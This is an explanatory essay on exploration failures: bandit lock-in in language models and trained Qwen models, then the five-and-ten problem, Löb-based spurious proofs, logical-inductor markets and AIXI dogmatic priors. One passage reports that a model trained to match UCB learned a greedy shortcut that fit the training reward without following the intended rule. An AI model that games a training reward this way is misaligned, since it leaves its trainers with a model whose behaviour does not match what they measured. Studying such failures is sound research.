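Neither comparison includes optimistic initial values. In the second study, UCB failed in three of 64 runs. Chen and colleagues had set its bonus to about a third of UCB1's, which makes long gaps between tries of an action more likely.

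The greedy learner abandoned the best action in a quarter of its runs, yet it earned an average of 1.01 per round. Thompson sampling earned 1.00, UCB 1.04 and epsilon-greedy 0.90. On average reward alone, the greedy learner would rank above two of these three remedies for lock-in.

Greedy-choice frequency alone is no better as a warning sign. Over the first 50 rounds, it was 91.3% for epsilon-greedy and 90.0% for the greedy learner, which spent five of those rounds trying each action once. Their suffix-failure rates were still very different.

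### GPT-4 and the wording of the prompt

The 2024 study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without any extra training. In each round, a prompt described the bandit and its history, and the model named an action. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the prompts in five ways:

- The actions were either buttons to press or advertisements to show.
- Some prompts hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation.
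- The history was either a raw list of rounds or a summary with each action's count and average reward.
- The model gave either one action or a probability for each.
- Some prompts asked it to reason step by step before answering.

Most GPT-4 prompts had only ten runs of 100 rounds, because each round needed a separate query. The table shows four of these prompts, all of which present the actions as buttons and were run with GPT-4's sampling randomness switched off. Rewards are medians, scaled so that always taking an inferior action has an expected score of 0 and always taking the best action has an expected score of 1.

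| | Suffix failures | Greedy choices | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history, no hint, no reasoning | 50% | 52% | 0.63 |
| Summary, no hint, no reasoning | 60% | 99% | 0.60 |
| Summary, hint and reasoning | 30% | 93% | 0.68 |
| The same, with a second reminder to reason | 0% | 69% | 0.47 |
| Thompson sampling, for comparison | 1% | 62% | 0.47 |

The last GPT-4 prompt was the only one to avoid both kinds of failure, yet it had the lowest reward of the four. The others did well in the runs where they happened to commit to the best action early. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the first prompt to 500 rounds, more than 60% of its 20 runs were suffix failures, and it earned much less reward than UCB and Thompson sampling.

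They also tested the successful prompt in 40 runs of 200 rounds each, and its suffix-failure rate was 3%. When they replaced the summary with the raw history, the rate rose to 12%. They saw this as a problem for more complex tasks, where producing a useful summary may be hard.

Some prompts that asked GPT-4 for probabilities also avoided suffix failures, but only because the model spread its choices almost evenly. On an easier bandit, with four actions and reward probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, most GPT-4 prompts had no suffix failures even though the model was close to greedy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generally did worse than GPT-4.

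### Training a model to play bandits

Chen and colleagues tested whether training would help. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 50-round bandits, always giving the model a summary of its results. One version learned from 32,000 worked examples of UCB's calculations. The others used reinforcement learning with one of three rewards. The first was the bandit's own reward. The second scored each choice from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best, using the true values, which removes the noise. The third was 1 when the model made the same choice as UCB and 0 otherwise.

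The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter models did over 300 rounds, on the same 64 bandits as the standard algorithms.

| | Average reward | Best action taken | Greedy choices | Suffix failures from round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Bandit rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Noise-free scores | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| Worked UCB examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
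| Reward for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |

Training raised reward and lowered regret, but it also introduced suffix failures. The model that learned to match UCB took the best action most often overall, but it also abandoned that action most often, in six of 64 runs (9.4%). The difference from the untrained model, which had no such failures, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference from UCB, which had three, could easily be.

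The untrained model kept returning to inferior actions and took the action with the highest average reward in only about two rounds out of three, so its lack of lock-in doesn't show that it explored well. After training, the models tended to take the best action either almost always or very rarely, as a greedy learner does.

The model's written reasoning suggests how the lock-in happened. After learning to match UCB, it cited this formula in 98% of its explanations:

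estimate + C√(ln(n + 1)/n),

where n is the number of times it has taken the action. UCB has ln t in place of ln(n + 1), so the learned bonus, unlike UCB's, does not grow while the model neglects an action.

The difference matters after just one failure in the safe-and-risky example. With C = 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues used for UCB, a risky action that fails in round 1 has a bonus of 0.416 in round 2 under either formula, which is less than the safe action's 0.5. In round 3, UCB's bonus rises to 0.524, so the learner tries the risky action again. The learned bonus stays at 0.416, so a learner using it never retries the risky action.

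When trained on rewards of 0 and 1, the model learned a bonus of C/√n. Banihashem and colleagues proved that fixed-width bonuses of this kind always leave some chance of lock-in.

Chen and colleagues argue that the training reward encouraged this shortcut. UCB makes the greedy choice in most rounds, so a model can match most of its decisions by choosing the action with the highest average reward. Early in training, the model wrote the correct formula but made arithmetic mistakes. Later, it still did not always follow its own formula, and when it deviated, it made the greedy choice more than 86% of the time.

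A model trained on worked examples with rewards of 0 and 1 later made systematic errors with negative rewards and often failed to use the scores it had just calculated.

### Newer models in simple bandits

Early commitment also appears in more recent models. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model pass each arithmetic question to one of two assistants, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. They tested GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B in 30 runs of 50 rounds each. All three often gave nearly every question to one assistant, and in many runs it was the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two but far less consistently than UCB.

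In a follow-up with success rates of 60% and 40%, Choi and colleagues counted a run as locked in if Qwen chose the worse assistant in most of the last ten rounds. This is a looser test than a suffix failure. The rate was 50%, no better than picking an assistant by coin toss at the start and keeping it, even though the prompt said that a rarely tried assistant might be underexplored. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt lowered the rate to 23.3%. When a calculator supplied the UCB scores, the rate fell to zero, so Qwen could follow the scores but not reliably calculate them.

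A language model normally picks each word at random from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested whether raising the temperature makes a model explore in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, using DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models looked for gold on planet X or planet Y and had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for reasoning. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 rounds.

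When both planets had gold with probability 0.25, the models at temperature 0 still chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. After finding nothing, they switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time. This was not lock-in, because the planets were equally good, but the same habit would cause lock-in if the neglected planet were better.

The models chose the better planet in 95% to 98% of rounds at temperature 0 when the probabilities were 0.75 and 0.25. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because the better planet was X, which the models almost always chose first anyway. The test doesn't show how often they would have found the better planet if it had been Y.

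Higher temperatures mostly left the rigid behaviour in place, with Gemini the main exception. At temperature 2, it switched after 51% of failures, but also after 32% of successes. It chose the better planet less often, down from 98% of the time to 65%, and its average total fell from 74 rewards to 50. Choosing the worse planet more often accounts for much more of this drop than invalid answers, the explanation Wang and colleagues give. Only about 2% of its answers were invalid, which could account for about two of the lost rewards. Like epsilon-greedy, this randomness made the model try both planets without favouring the one it had tried less often.

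### Action names and negative rewards

A language model can also underestimate an action before trying it, because of the action's name. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite a choice of three actions with rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the version without noise, trying each action once was enough to find the best one. The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always taking the best action) to 1 (always taking the worst), with ranges covering three scenarios.

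| | Random strings as names | Worst action named "Highest", best named "Lowest" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 to 0.47 | 0.79 to 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In one scenario, OLMo took the worst action in essentially every round. This resembles lock-in caused by low starting values, since there was no noise to produce bad luck. Gemini was much less sensitive to these names, but its regret rose to 0.56 when it had to recommend clothes and the garments' names suggested the wrong choice.

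The models explored more when Austin and colleagues made the rewards negative (−25, −50 and −75), even though the gaps between the actions were the same. The researchers think the models learned during training to expect rewards on a certain scale. If so, the effect is similar to that of optimistic initial values. A reward of −75 is far enough below what the model expects that it tries another action, but a reward of 25 may be high enough that a model that hasn't seen the 75 stays with the action it chose.

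In a further test, the researchers chose the model's first action and varied the reward between −2 and 2. OLMo and Qwen3 were much more likely to switch after a negative reward. Gemini showed this effect in only one scenario. The main experiments had just ten runs per condition, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

A warning that the names might be misleading, together with an instruction to explore, made the models try more actions. This usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when the names were helpful.

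### Exploration in larger search tasks

In most practical tasks, a model has far more than five options. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B often settled near a local peak and spent most of its remaining queries there. Simple strategies that explored first and then exploited did better.

Mistakes are harder to identify in such tasks. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, measure errors from actions alone. An agent moves around a partly hidden grid to find and complete tasks in the right order. The method counts a move as an error if it brings the agent no closer to anything useful, or if the agent keeps retracing its steps without making progress. Such a move is an exploration error if the agent has no task ready to complete, and an exploitation error if the final goal is ready. When either exploring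 or completing a task would be reasonable, a wasted move counts as both.

Across 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lower exploration error was strongly associated with higher success, while exploitation error had almost no relation to success. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but later in a run Opus tended to go straight to the goal, while Gemini kept visiting new squares on the way.

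Giving GPT-4.1 an organised record of the map and tasks raised its success rate from 63.0% to 92.6% and cut its exploration error rate from 0.297 to 0.053. Park and colleagues caution that the error rates do not fully measure ability, because each agent's path determines which situations it faces.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested newer models on a simulated protein search with 160,000 candidates and 60 noisy measurements. On the computer-generated problem, two simple strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements for repeat tests. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 94% and DeepSeek V3.1 91%, while GPT-6.1 Sol used 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 14%. All five models ended with a worse candidate than either simple strategy. On one of the two real protein datasets, however, GPT-6.1 Sol's average result was better than every simple strategy's.

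The models seem to have kept testing a favourite because they had to name new candidates themselves and most of their suggestions were invalid, rather than because of lock-in, which looks similar. When Karim and Keon gave the three heaviest repeaters a list of untried candidates, all three repeated fewer tests. A running summary of past results changed their repeat rate by at most five percentage points.

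Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It often chose its final candidate after a single measurement, which may have been high by luck.

The newest models in the fixed-action bandit studies are OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. These studies are evidence that language models can lock in, but they don't measure how often the strongest models of late 2026 do so.

### What choices reveal about value estimates

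A suffix failure shows that a model stopped taking the best action, but not why. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 had suffix failures in 60% of runs with summarised histories and no hint or reasoning. In these runs it took the action with the highest average reward 99% of the time, almost exactly as the greedy rule would. With raw histories, it failed nearly as often, in 50% of runs, but made the greedy choice only 52% of the time. It may have miscalculated the averages or followed some other rule.

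Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to settle the question by looking at single decisions. They gave GPT-3.5 and the standard algorithms histories of 30 rounds and recorded the next choice. UCB chose greedily 55% to 84% of the time, depending on which algorithm had produced the history. GPT-3.5's choices fell within the normal range for UCB and Thompson sampling under two prompts that had failed over full runs.

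A model may also misjudge which action the data favour. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploitation separately from exploration and found that their models did worse than simple linear regression, even with help from tools and summaries. Some apparent failures to explore may therefore come from misreading the data.

Wang and colleagues inferred value estimates by fitting a learning model to their results. The model updates each estimate with a constant step size, and a determinism parameter sets how strongly it favours the option with the higher estimate. The best fits had small step sizes and put determinism at or near its upper limit of 5 in almost every condition. But even at that limit, a learner with estimates of 0.25 and 0 would choose the lower-valued option 22% of the time. At temperature 0, the language models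 switched far less often than that. Part of their rigidity may therefore come from a tendency to repeat the last choice, whatever its estimated value. Wang and colleagues suggest adding such a tendency to future versions of the learning model.

Other researchers have looked for value estimates inside the models. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, broke down the internal activity of Llama 3 70B into simpler components. Some of these closely matched the Q-learning error, which is the gap between the target and the current estimate. They altered these components and showed that the model uses them to calculate such errors and action values. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "value neurons", whose activity reflects a model's estimate of the reward from its current state.

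These methods could test for lock-in directly. Researchers would need to find the model's estimate of the best action's value during a suffix failure and check that it stays too low. If raising that estimate made the model take the action again, the low estimate would be a cause of the failure.

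## The five-and-ten problem

The learners described so far underestimate an action because of poor rewards, low starting values or misleading names. An agent can also form a false belief about an action purely by reasoning about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between $5 and $10 and cares only about how much it gets. It knows its own program and the program that sets the payoff, so it has nothing left to learn from experience. Demski and Garrabrant show in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent can still take the $5.

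*5-and-10*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, gives an informal version. An agent choosing between 5 and 10 dollars knows that it always takes the larger sum. It reasons that if it took the 5, then 5 dollars would have to be more than 10, so it takes the 5. Its mistake is to treat its own choice as evidence about which sum is larger.

### Dividing zero by zero

A common way to compare actions is to calculate the expected payoff given each one, using conditional probability:

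P(gets 10 | takes the 10) = P(takes the 10 and gets 10) / P(takes the 10).

Suppose the agent has worked out from its program that it will take the 5. The probability that it takes the 10 is then 0, and so is the probability that it takes the 10 and gets 10 dollars. The formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent has nothing to compare with the payoff of the 5.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the difficulty is general. A deterministic agent in a deterministic world takes exactly one action, so an accurate description of that world gives every other action a probability of zero. Standard probability theory makes this hard to avoid, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including facts about what the agent's own program outputs.

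People easily choose the 10 over the 5. Someone sure to take the 10 might think they would have to be blind to take the 5. That prediction is absurd but harmless, because it concerns the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant worry about an agent that makes an equally absurd prediction about taking the 10.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Their example replaces probabilities with proofs. Write A for the action the agent takes and U for the payoff. The program for the world, which they call the universe, is simple: it pays 5 if A = 5 and 10 if A = 10. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

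(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10, and the arrow means "if … then". If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Each program can refer to the other's code, and the agent's can refer to its own, through a standard programming technique called quining.

The design looks sensible because the agent takes the 10 by default and gives it up only for a proof that the 5 pays more. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, considers such agents as a realistic alternative to perfect maximisers, since they only look for an improvement on a fallback option. One would expect this agent to find no proof in favour of the 5, because the universe pays 10 for the 10.

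### Löb's theorem

The unexpected proof comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about their own proofs. Write □P for "P is provable in the system". Löb's theorem is that if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. In symbols,

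□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem implies that the system can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it can prove anyway, although people generally trust proofs and so might expect the condition to hold for any sentence. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Proving □P → P for this sentence would mean proving that the system never proves 0 = 1, and so that it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1, and this result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

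Löb's theorem can also have good effects. Levine describes two programs that each cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. The theorem implies that both can prove this, so both cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's.

### How the agent proves that the 10 pays nothing

Let P be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

The argument in *Embedded Agency* then runs as follows.

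1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent, given enough time, finds a proof of P. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the 5.
3. The universe pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not take the 10, so the condition "A = 10" is false. An "if" sentence with a false condition is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. P is therefore true if it is provable. Steps 1 to 4 use only logic and the text of the two programs, so the formal system can go through them itself and prove □P → P.
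6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

Step 4 relies on the usual meaning of "if" in logic, where "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. "If 7 is even, then 7 is greater than 100" is true because 7 is not even. Likewise, "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true because the agent takes the 5.

"If the agent takes the 10, it gets 10" is also true, and the agent can prove it from the universe's program. The two sentences are consistent, and together they imply only that the agent does not take the 10, which is correct. The logic is sound, but the agent misuses it. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that the agent treats a logical "if" as a prediction of what an action would bring about, although the sentence can be true for reasons unrelated to the action's effects. Demski and Garrabrant call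 the proof of P a spurious proof, and the belief it supports a spurious counterfactual.

More search time makes the problem worse, because an agent that stops too early to find a proof in favour of the 5 takes the 10 by default. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which researchers use for searches limited to proofs of a certain length. The theorem guarantees a self-fulfilling proof for every limit above some threshold, provided the system can verify in advance that the sentence would fulfil itself. Levine lists the size of such thresholds as an open problem. Once the agent has found the spurious proof, further reasoning cannot refute it, because P is true.

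### Why the argument favours the 5

The mirror image of P is the sentence that taking the 10 pays 10 and taking the 5 pays 0. In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a forum post on the same problem, Eigil Rischel asked why Löb's theorem does not also give a proof of this sentence, which would make the agent take the 10.

The mirror argument fails at step 2. A proof of the mirror sentence would not be enough to make this agent take the 10, because the agent must also find no proof that favours the 5. Showing this within the formal system would require ruling out that the system proves both sentences. Rischel concluded, after a reply from another commenter, Gurkenglas, that this amounts to assuming that the system is consistent, which it cannot prove about itself.

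The asymmetry therefore comes from the agent's program, which requires a proof only for taking the 5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by building it in. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof that ranks the two actions and take the higher-ranked one. Its choice would depend on the order in which it searches the proofs.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a reader's post, objects to step 2 because, even if P is provable, an agent that acts on the first ranking it proves might first prove one that favours the 10. To prove □P → P, the agent would already have to know that this will not happen. The objection is correct for such agents, but it does not affect the program in *Embedded Agency*, which ignores any proof that favours the 10 and keeps searching.

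Benson-Tilsen analyzes an agent that does know its search order. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any sentence is provable. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

Suppose the first payoff the agent checks is 5 for taking the 5 and 0 for taking the 10. If the system could prove that the agent does not take the 10, it could also prove every sentence that begins "if the agent takes the 10". The agent would then record 5 for the 5 and 0 for the 10, and take the 5. So if the system can prove that the agent does not take the 10, the agent does not take it, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

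If the agent instead checks a payoff of 10 first for both actions, it takes the 10. Benson-Tilsen proves that starting with the highest possible payoff for every action is the only order that guarantees the best choice whatever the true payoffs are. This order has much the same effect as the "chicken rule", under which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it will not take.

An agent that does not compare actions avoids the problem. Fallenstein considers an agent that takes any action it can prove is good enough, such as one that pays at least 7. The agent needs to prove "if I take this action, I get at least 7" only for the action it takes. Since it does take that action, the condition is true, so the sentence cannot be true merely because its condition is false.

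### Whether this counts as a failure

Another commenter, Ian Televan, doubted that the example shows anything wrong, because the program does not calculate which action pays more and so unsurprisingly fails to take that action. Demski replied that an agent's design should be judged by how well the agent does, and this one takes 5 dollars when it could have 10. Someone unaware of spurious proofs might write such a program by accident, and according to Demski, someone once seriously proposed something like it.

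Demski also agreed that the problem disappears if the agent reasons only about the universe and ignores what it knows about its own program. The agent can then treat the payoff as a function of its action, as a bandit learner does. But it is hard to say how an agent should separate itself from the world when it is part of that world and can reason about itself as it does about anything else.

Demski and Garrabrant use the example to isolate a gap in the theory. Even when an agent has complete knowledge and faces a trivial choice, it is unclear how the agent should work out what would happen if it took an action that it won't take. They do not present the example as a prediction that intelligent machines will pass up money.

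### Starting with the shortest proofs

An obvious fix is to have the even-handed agent look at short proofs first. This works in the simple universe. The legitimate proof that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10 is only a few lines long, so the agent finds it before any spurious proof and takes the 10.

The repair fails when the universe is harder to predict. Suppose that the universe runs a long calculation before it pays 10 for the 10, but the result never affects the payment. An honest proof now has to follow the calculation to the end, which makes it longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because in that proof the agent takes the 5 and the calculation never runs. The agent therefore finds the spurious proof first.

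This example comes from an earlier post, Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which gave the first concrete construction of such a proof. Slepnev's agent receives a proof from a separate program and, if the proof is valid, takes the action it shows to be best. The separate program searches only for a proof that the worse action is best. By Löb's theorem it finds one. Because this proof is valid, it passes the agent's check, and the agent takes the worse action.

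Slepnev adds that a spurious proof can also lead to the right choice. If the long calculation ends with a payment of 0, the 5 is better, but the agent may choose it because of the spurious proof. Its behaviour would then not show that its reasoning was wrong.

### Uncertainty about the hardware

Another easy answer is that no real agent can be certain what it will do. Even if it knows its program perfectly, its hardware could fail. The probability of taking the 10 would then be small rather than zero, so the formula would no longer give 0/0.

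Demski and Garrabrant give two replies. First, the spurious proof often still works despite the uncertainty, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same argument within that 95%. Second, a conditional probability can have a value without being a sensible guide to action.

Suppose the agent almost always takes the 5, and would take the 10 only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which has a one in a billion chance of happening and would cost 50 dollars to repair. Given that it takes the 10, the agent expects 10 − 50 = −40 dollars, so it prefers the 5. The tiny probability does not change this result, because it appears in both the numerator and denominator of the conditional expectation and cancels out. The ray causes the loss, but the agent's calculation counts it against taking the 10. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent reasoning this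 way would even pay to have itself reset after taking the better action, since it would see that action as a sign of damage.

Gurkenglas proposed a more precise kind of uncertainty, in which the agent never gives either action a probability of exactly zero. If it proved that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 0, it would still take the 10 with a tiny probability ε. The proved statement implies an average payoff of 5 − 5ε, but the actual average would be 5 + 5ε. The statement would therefore be false, so proving it would not make it true, and Löb's theorem would not apply.

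Garrabrant replied that this is exploration, since the agent does sometimes take the 10, and that uncertainty without any chance of acting on it would be unjustified. Gurkenglas explained that ε was meant to be infinitely small, so the agent would never take the 10 in practice. Garrabrant thought the designer would then be giving the agent an account of what each action causes, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

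Garrabrant also suggested that the loop could return through another agent. Suppose a twin running the same program faces the same choice, and both get nothing if they choose differently. A proof that the twin takes the 5 would then make the 10 look worthless, even if the agent leaves its own choice open. Gurkenglas replied that the twin's choice would be just as open, so no such proof would exist.

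### A market that prices sentences

A realistic agent would often have to act on probabilities rather than proofs. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that a similar failure can occur when it does.

A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical and logical sentences before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a market in which a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true, and the share's price on a given day serves as the sentence's probability. A slow process of deduction proves more and more sentences, which settles the bets on them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a logical inductor by the condition that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. Roughly, this means that no such trader can make unlimited profits while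 risking only a limited loss.

In Garrabrant's version, the agent faces the choice every day. On day n its payoff is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, which is 0.5 for the 5 and 1 for the 10. The agent compares the market's expected payoffs conditional on each action, then takes the 5 if its expected payoff is higher and the 10 otherwise. Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor with which the agent eventually settles on the 5, even though the 10 has the higher payoff.

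The construction gives most of the market's money to one trader, which bets through conditional contracts that count only if a stated condition holds. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes such a contract as roughly free and worthless wherever its condition is false. For example, the trader could offer to pay the agent's payoff in return for a fee of 0.01, with both payments due only if the agent takes the 10. By offering many such contracts, the trader pushes the market's expected payoff for the 10 down to about 0.

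The same trader keeps the expected payoff for the 5 at about 0.5, which is accurate. Each day then goes the same way:

1. The market expects 0.5 from the 5 and about 0 from the 10, so the agent takes the 5.
2. The bets on the 5 prove correct, so the trader loses nothing on them.
3. The bets on the 10 are void. If the agent had taken the 10, the trader would have lost 0.99 on each contract in the example, but no payment is due.
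4. The trader still has its money and places the same bets the next day.

A trader that knows the 10 pays 1 can bet against the dominant trader, but its bets are void too, so it never gains the wealth needed to correct the price. The wrong price also satisfies the definition of a logical inductor, because no trader can profit from bets that never pay out.

A commenter, William_S, asked whether the market could be designed to always give each action at least some minimum probability. Sam Eisenstat replied that the dominant trader would lose no money this way, because its contracts pay out only if the agent actually takes the 10, whatever probability the market assigns to that. Garrabrant therefore considers forcing the agent to explore.

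### A fault in the approximation?

The commenter cousin_it suggested that this obstacle may come from the approximation, since an idealised agent with a halting oracle can solve the problem without the chicken rule. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, describes such an agent. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the payoff it is checking.

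In the five-and-ten problem, this agent first considers a payoff of 10. At this stage, it could wrongly take the 5 only if the system proved "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 10". The agent would respond to such a proof by taking the 5 and getting only 5, so the system would have proved something false. As long as the system proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent takes the 10. The method needs the oracle because an ordinary program cannot in general determine that a sentence has no proof.

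Eisenstat's reply applies to logical inductors themselves. Garrabrant's example works only if the market's prices can conflict with simple logic. Suppose instead that the market is propositionally consistent, meaning its prices always follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and that it gives probability 1 to everything already proved. The rule Uₙ = Aₙ/10 makes it easy to prove that if the agent takes the 10, its payoff is 1. The market must then give zero probability to the agent taking the 10 and getting any other payoff. As long as the probability of taking the 10 is above zero, the expected payoff given the 10 is exactly 1, and no amount of money spent in the market can lower it.

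This removes the failure from Garrabrant's example, but only because the payoff of each action is easy to prove there. Eisenstat said the example illustrates harder problems, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action would yield and has to generalise from experience. Logical consistency does not determine the price of the 10 in those problems, and Eisenstat expected them to require new ideas. It is also unclear how often a market would contain such a dominant trader. Eisenstat defended the assumption as a worst case, which researchers use because the detailed behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse. Eisenstat thought failures found this way would probably matter for very capable agents, but was not certain.

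## How far the two failures are alike

In both greedy lock-in and the five-and-ten problem, the agent avoids an action because it assigns the action a low value, so it gets no feedback that would correct the value. *Embedded Agency* describes this loop in terms of counterfactuals, meaning beliefs about what would happen if the agent took an action. A spurious counterfactual makes an action look bad, so the agent avoids it and may never get evidence against the belief. With "estimate" in place of "counterfactual", this also describes the greedy learner whose estimate of the risky action stays at 0.33.

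Demski and Garrabrant add that in proof-based reasoning, avoiding the action can also help make the belief true. This doesn't happen in a bandit, where the risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 whatever the learner believes or does.

### Five points of comparison

The low values have different origins. A greedy learner's low value comes from unlucky rewards, which cause failure in only some runs, or from a low starting estimate. The proof-searching agent gets its low value by reasoning about its own program, so given enough time to search, it takes the 5 in every run. A greedy learner that starts with an estimate of 0 for the risky action also fails in every run, but its designer can fix that by raising the estimate. The proof-searching agent has no starting estimate to raise, because its belief follows from its decision rule.

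The greedy learner's belief is also false, and taking the risky action a few hundred times would show that it is worth more than 0.33. By contrast, the sentence "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true because the agent takes the 5, which makes the condition false. An agent rewritten to take the 10 would get 10, but this would not refute the sentence, which is about the original program.

A greedy learner that underestimates an action needs more data to correct its estimate. If three tries returned 1, 0 and 0, more thought would not change their average, though it could lead a more sophisticated learner to conclude that three tries are too few. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent has no more data to collect, and more thinking time only makes it more likely to find the spurious proof.

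Lock-in also requires a repeated choice. Taking the safe action once loses 0.2 in expected reward, and it becomes lock-in only if the learner keeps repeating it forever, whereas the five-and-ten agent can fail in a single choice. This difference affects how useful exploration is. In the comments on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a forum post proposing a test of how well agents predict the results of their actions, one participant called exploration a hack that good decisions should not require. Another asked why, then, nearly all bandit algorithms rely on it to prevent "spurious underestimates". A third replied that a bandit has many rounds, so the learner can use later what it finds out early. In a one-shot problem, exploration serves only to give the untaken action a well-defined value.

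The greedy learner does not predict its own action. An observer could read its next choice from its table of estimates, but the learner's estimate of the risky action does not depend on how likely it is to take that action. The table always holds a number for an untaken action, so the 0/0 of the five-and-ten problem cannot arise. A bandit comes closest when it computes the average reward of an action it has never tried, which is zero reward divided by zero tries. Programs use a starting value instead, which may be badly wrong but still allows a comparison.

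An agent that calculates payoffs by conditioning on its own action has no such simple way to fill in a missing payoff. Soares and Fallenstein write that it would need an account of what follows from a false statement about its own program, including which laws of logic would fail and how this would affect other statements. They are not sure these questions are meaningful.

Q-learning is slightly closer to self-prediction than a bandit learner is. Its target relies on a very crude forecast of the learner's own behaviour, namely that it will take the action with the highest estimate in the next state. In the chain of three states, the value of moving on from state 2 fell because the forecast was that the learner would then take the safe action in state 3.

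### Cases in between

Garrabrant's agent, which acts on the prices in a market for sentences, has features of both failures. Garrabrant called the obstacle "Untaken Actions are not Observable", which would describe a bandit equally well. He regarded the spurious counterfactuals of proof-based agents as another form of the same problem. The agent faces the choice every day, and the market's low price for the 10 is wrong. That price comes from one trader's initial wealth, much as lock-in can come from a low starting value. The bets that could correct it are void because the agent takes the 5, whether or not the market predicted that. But the agent values the 10 by conditioning on taking it, which a bandit learner never does.

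A Bayesian agent can get stuck without reasoning about itself. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. It starts with a probability for every computable environment, updates these probabilities on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Unlike a greedy learner, it accounts for the value of information. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) still constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy, as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold ε.

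The construction starts with AIXI's ordinary expectations and adds an environment that matches them exactly while the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, this environment gives reward 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The added environment has probability 1/(1 + ε). Since rewards are at most 1, departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, while following it is worth more than ε. As long as the agent follows the policy, its observations fit the ordinary expectations and the added environment equally well, so the probability of hell never changes.

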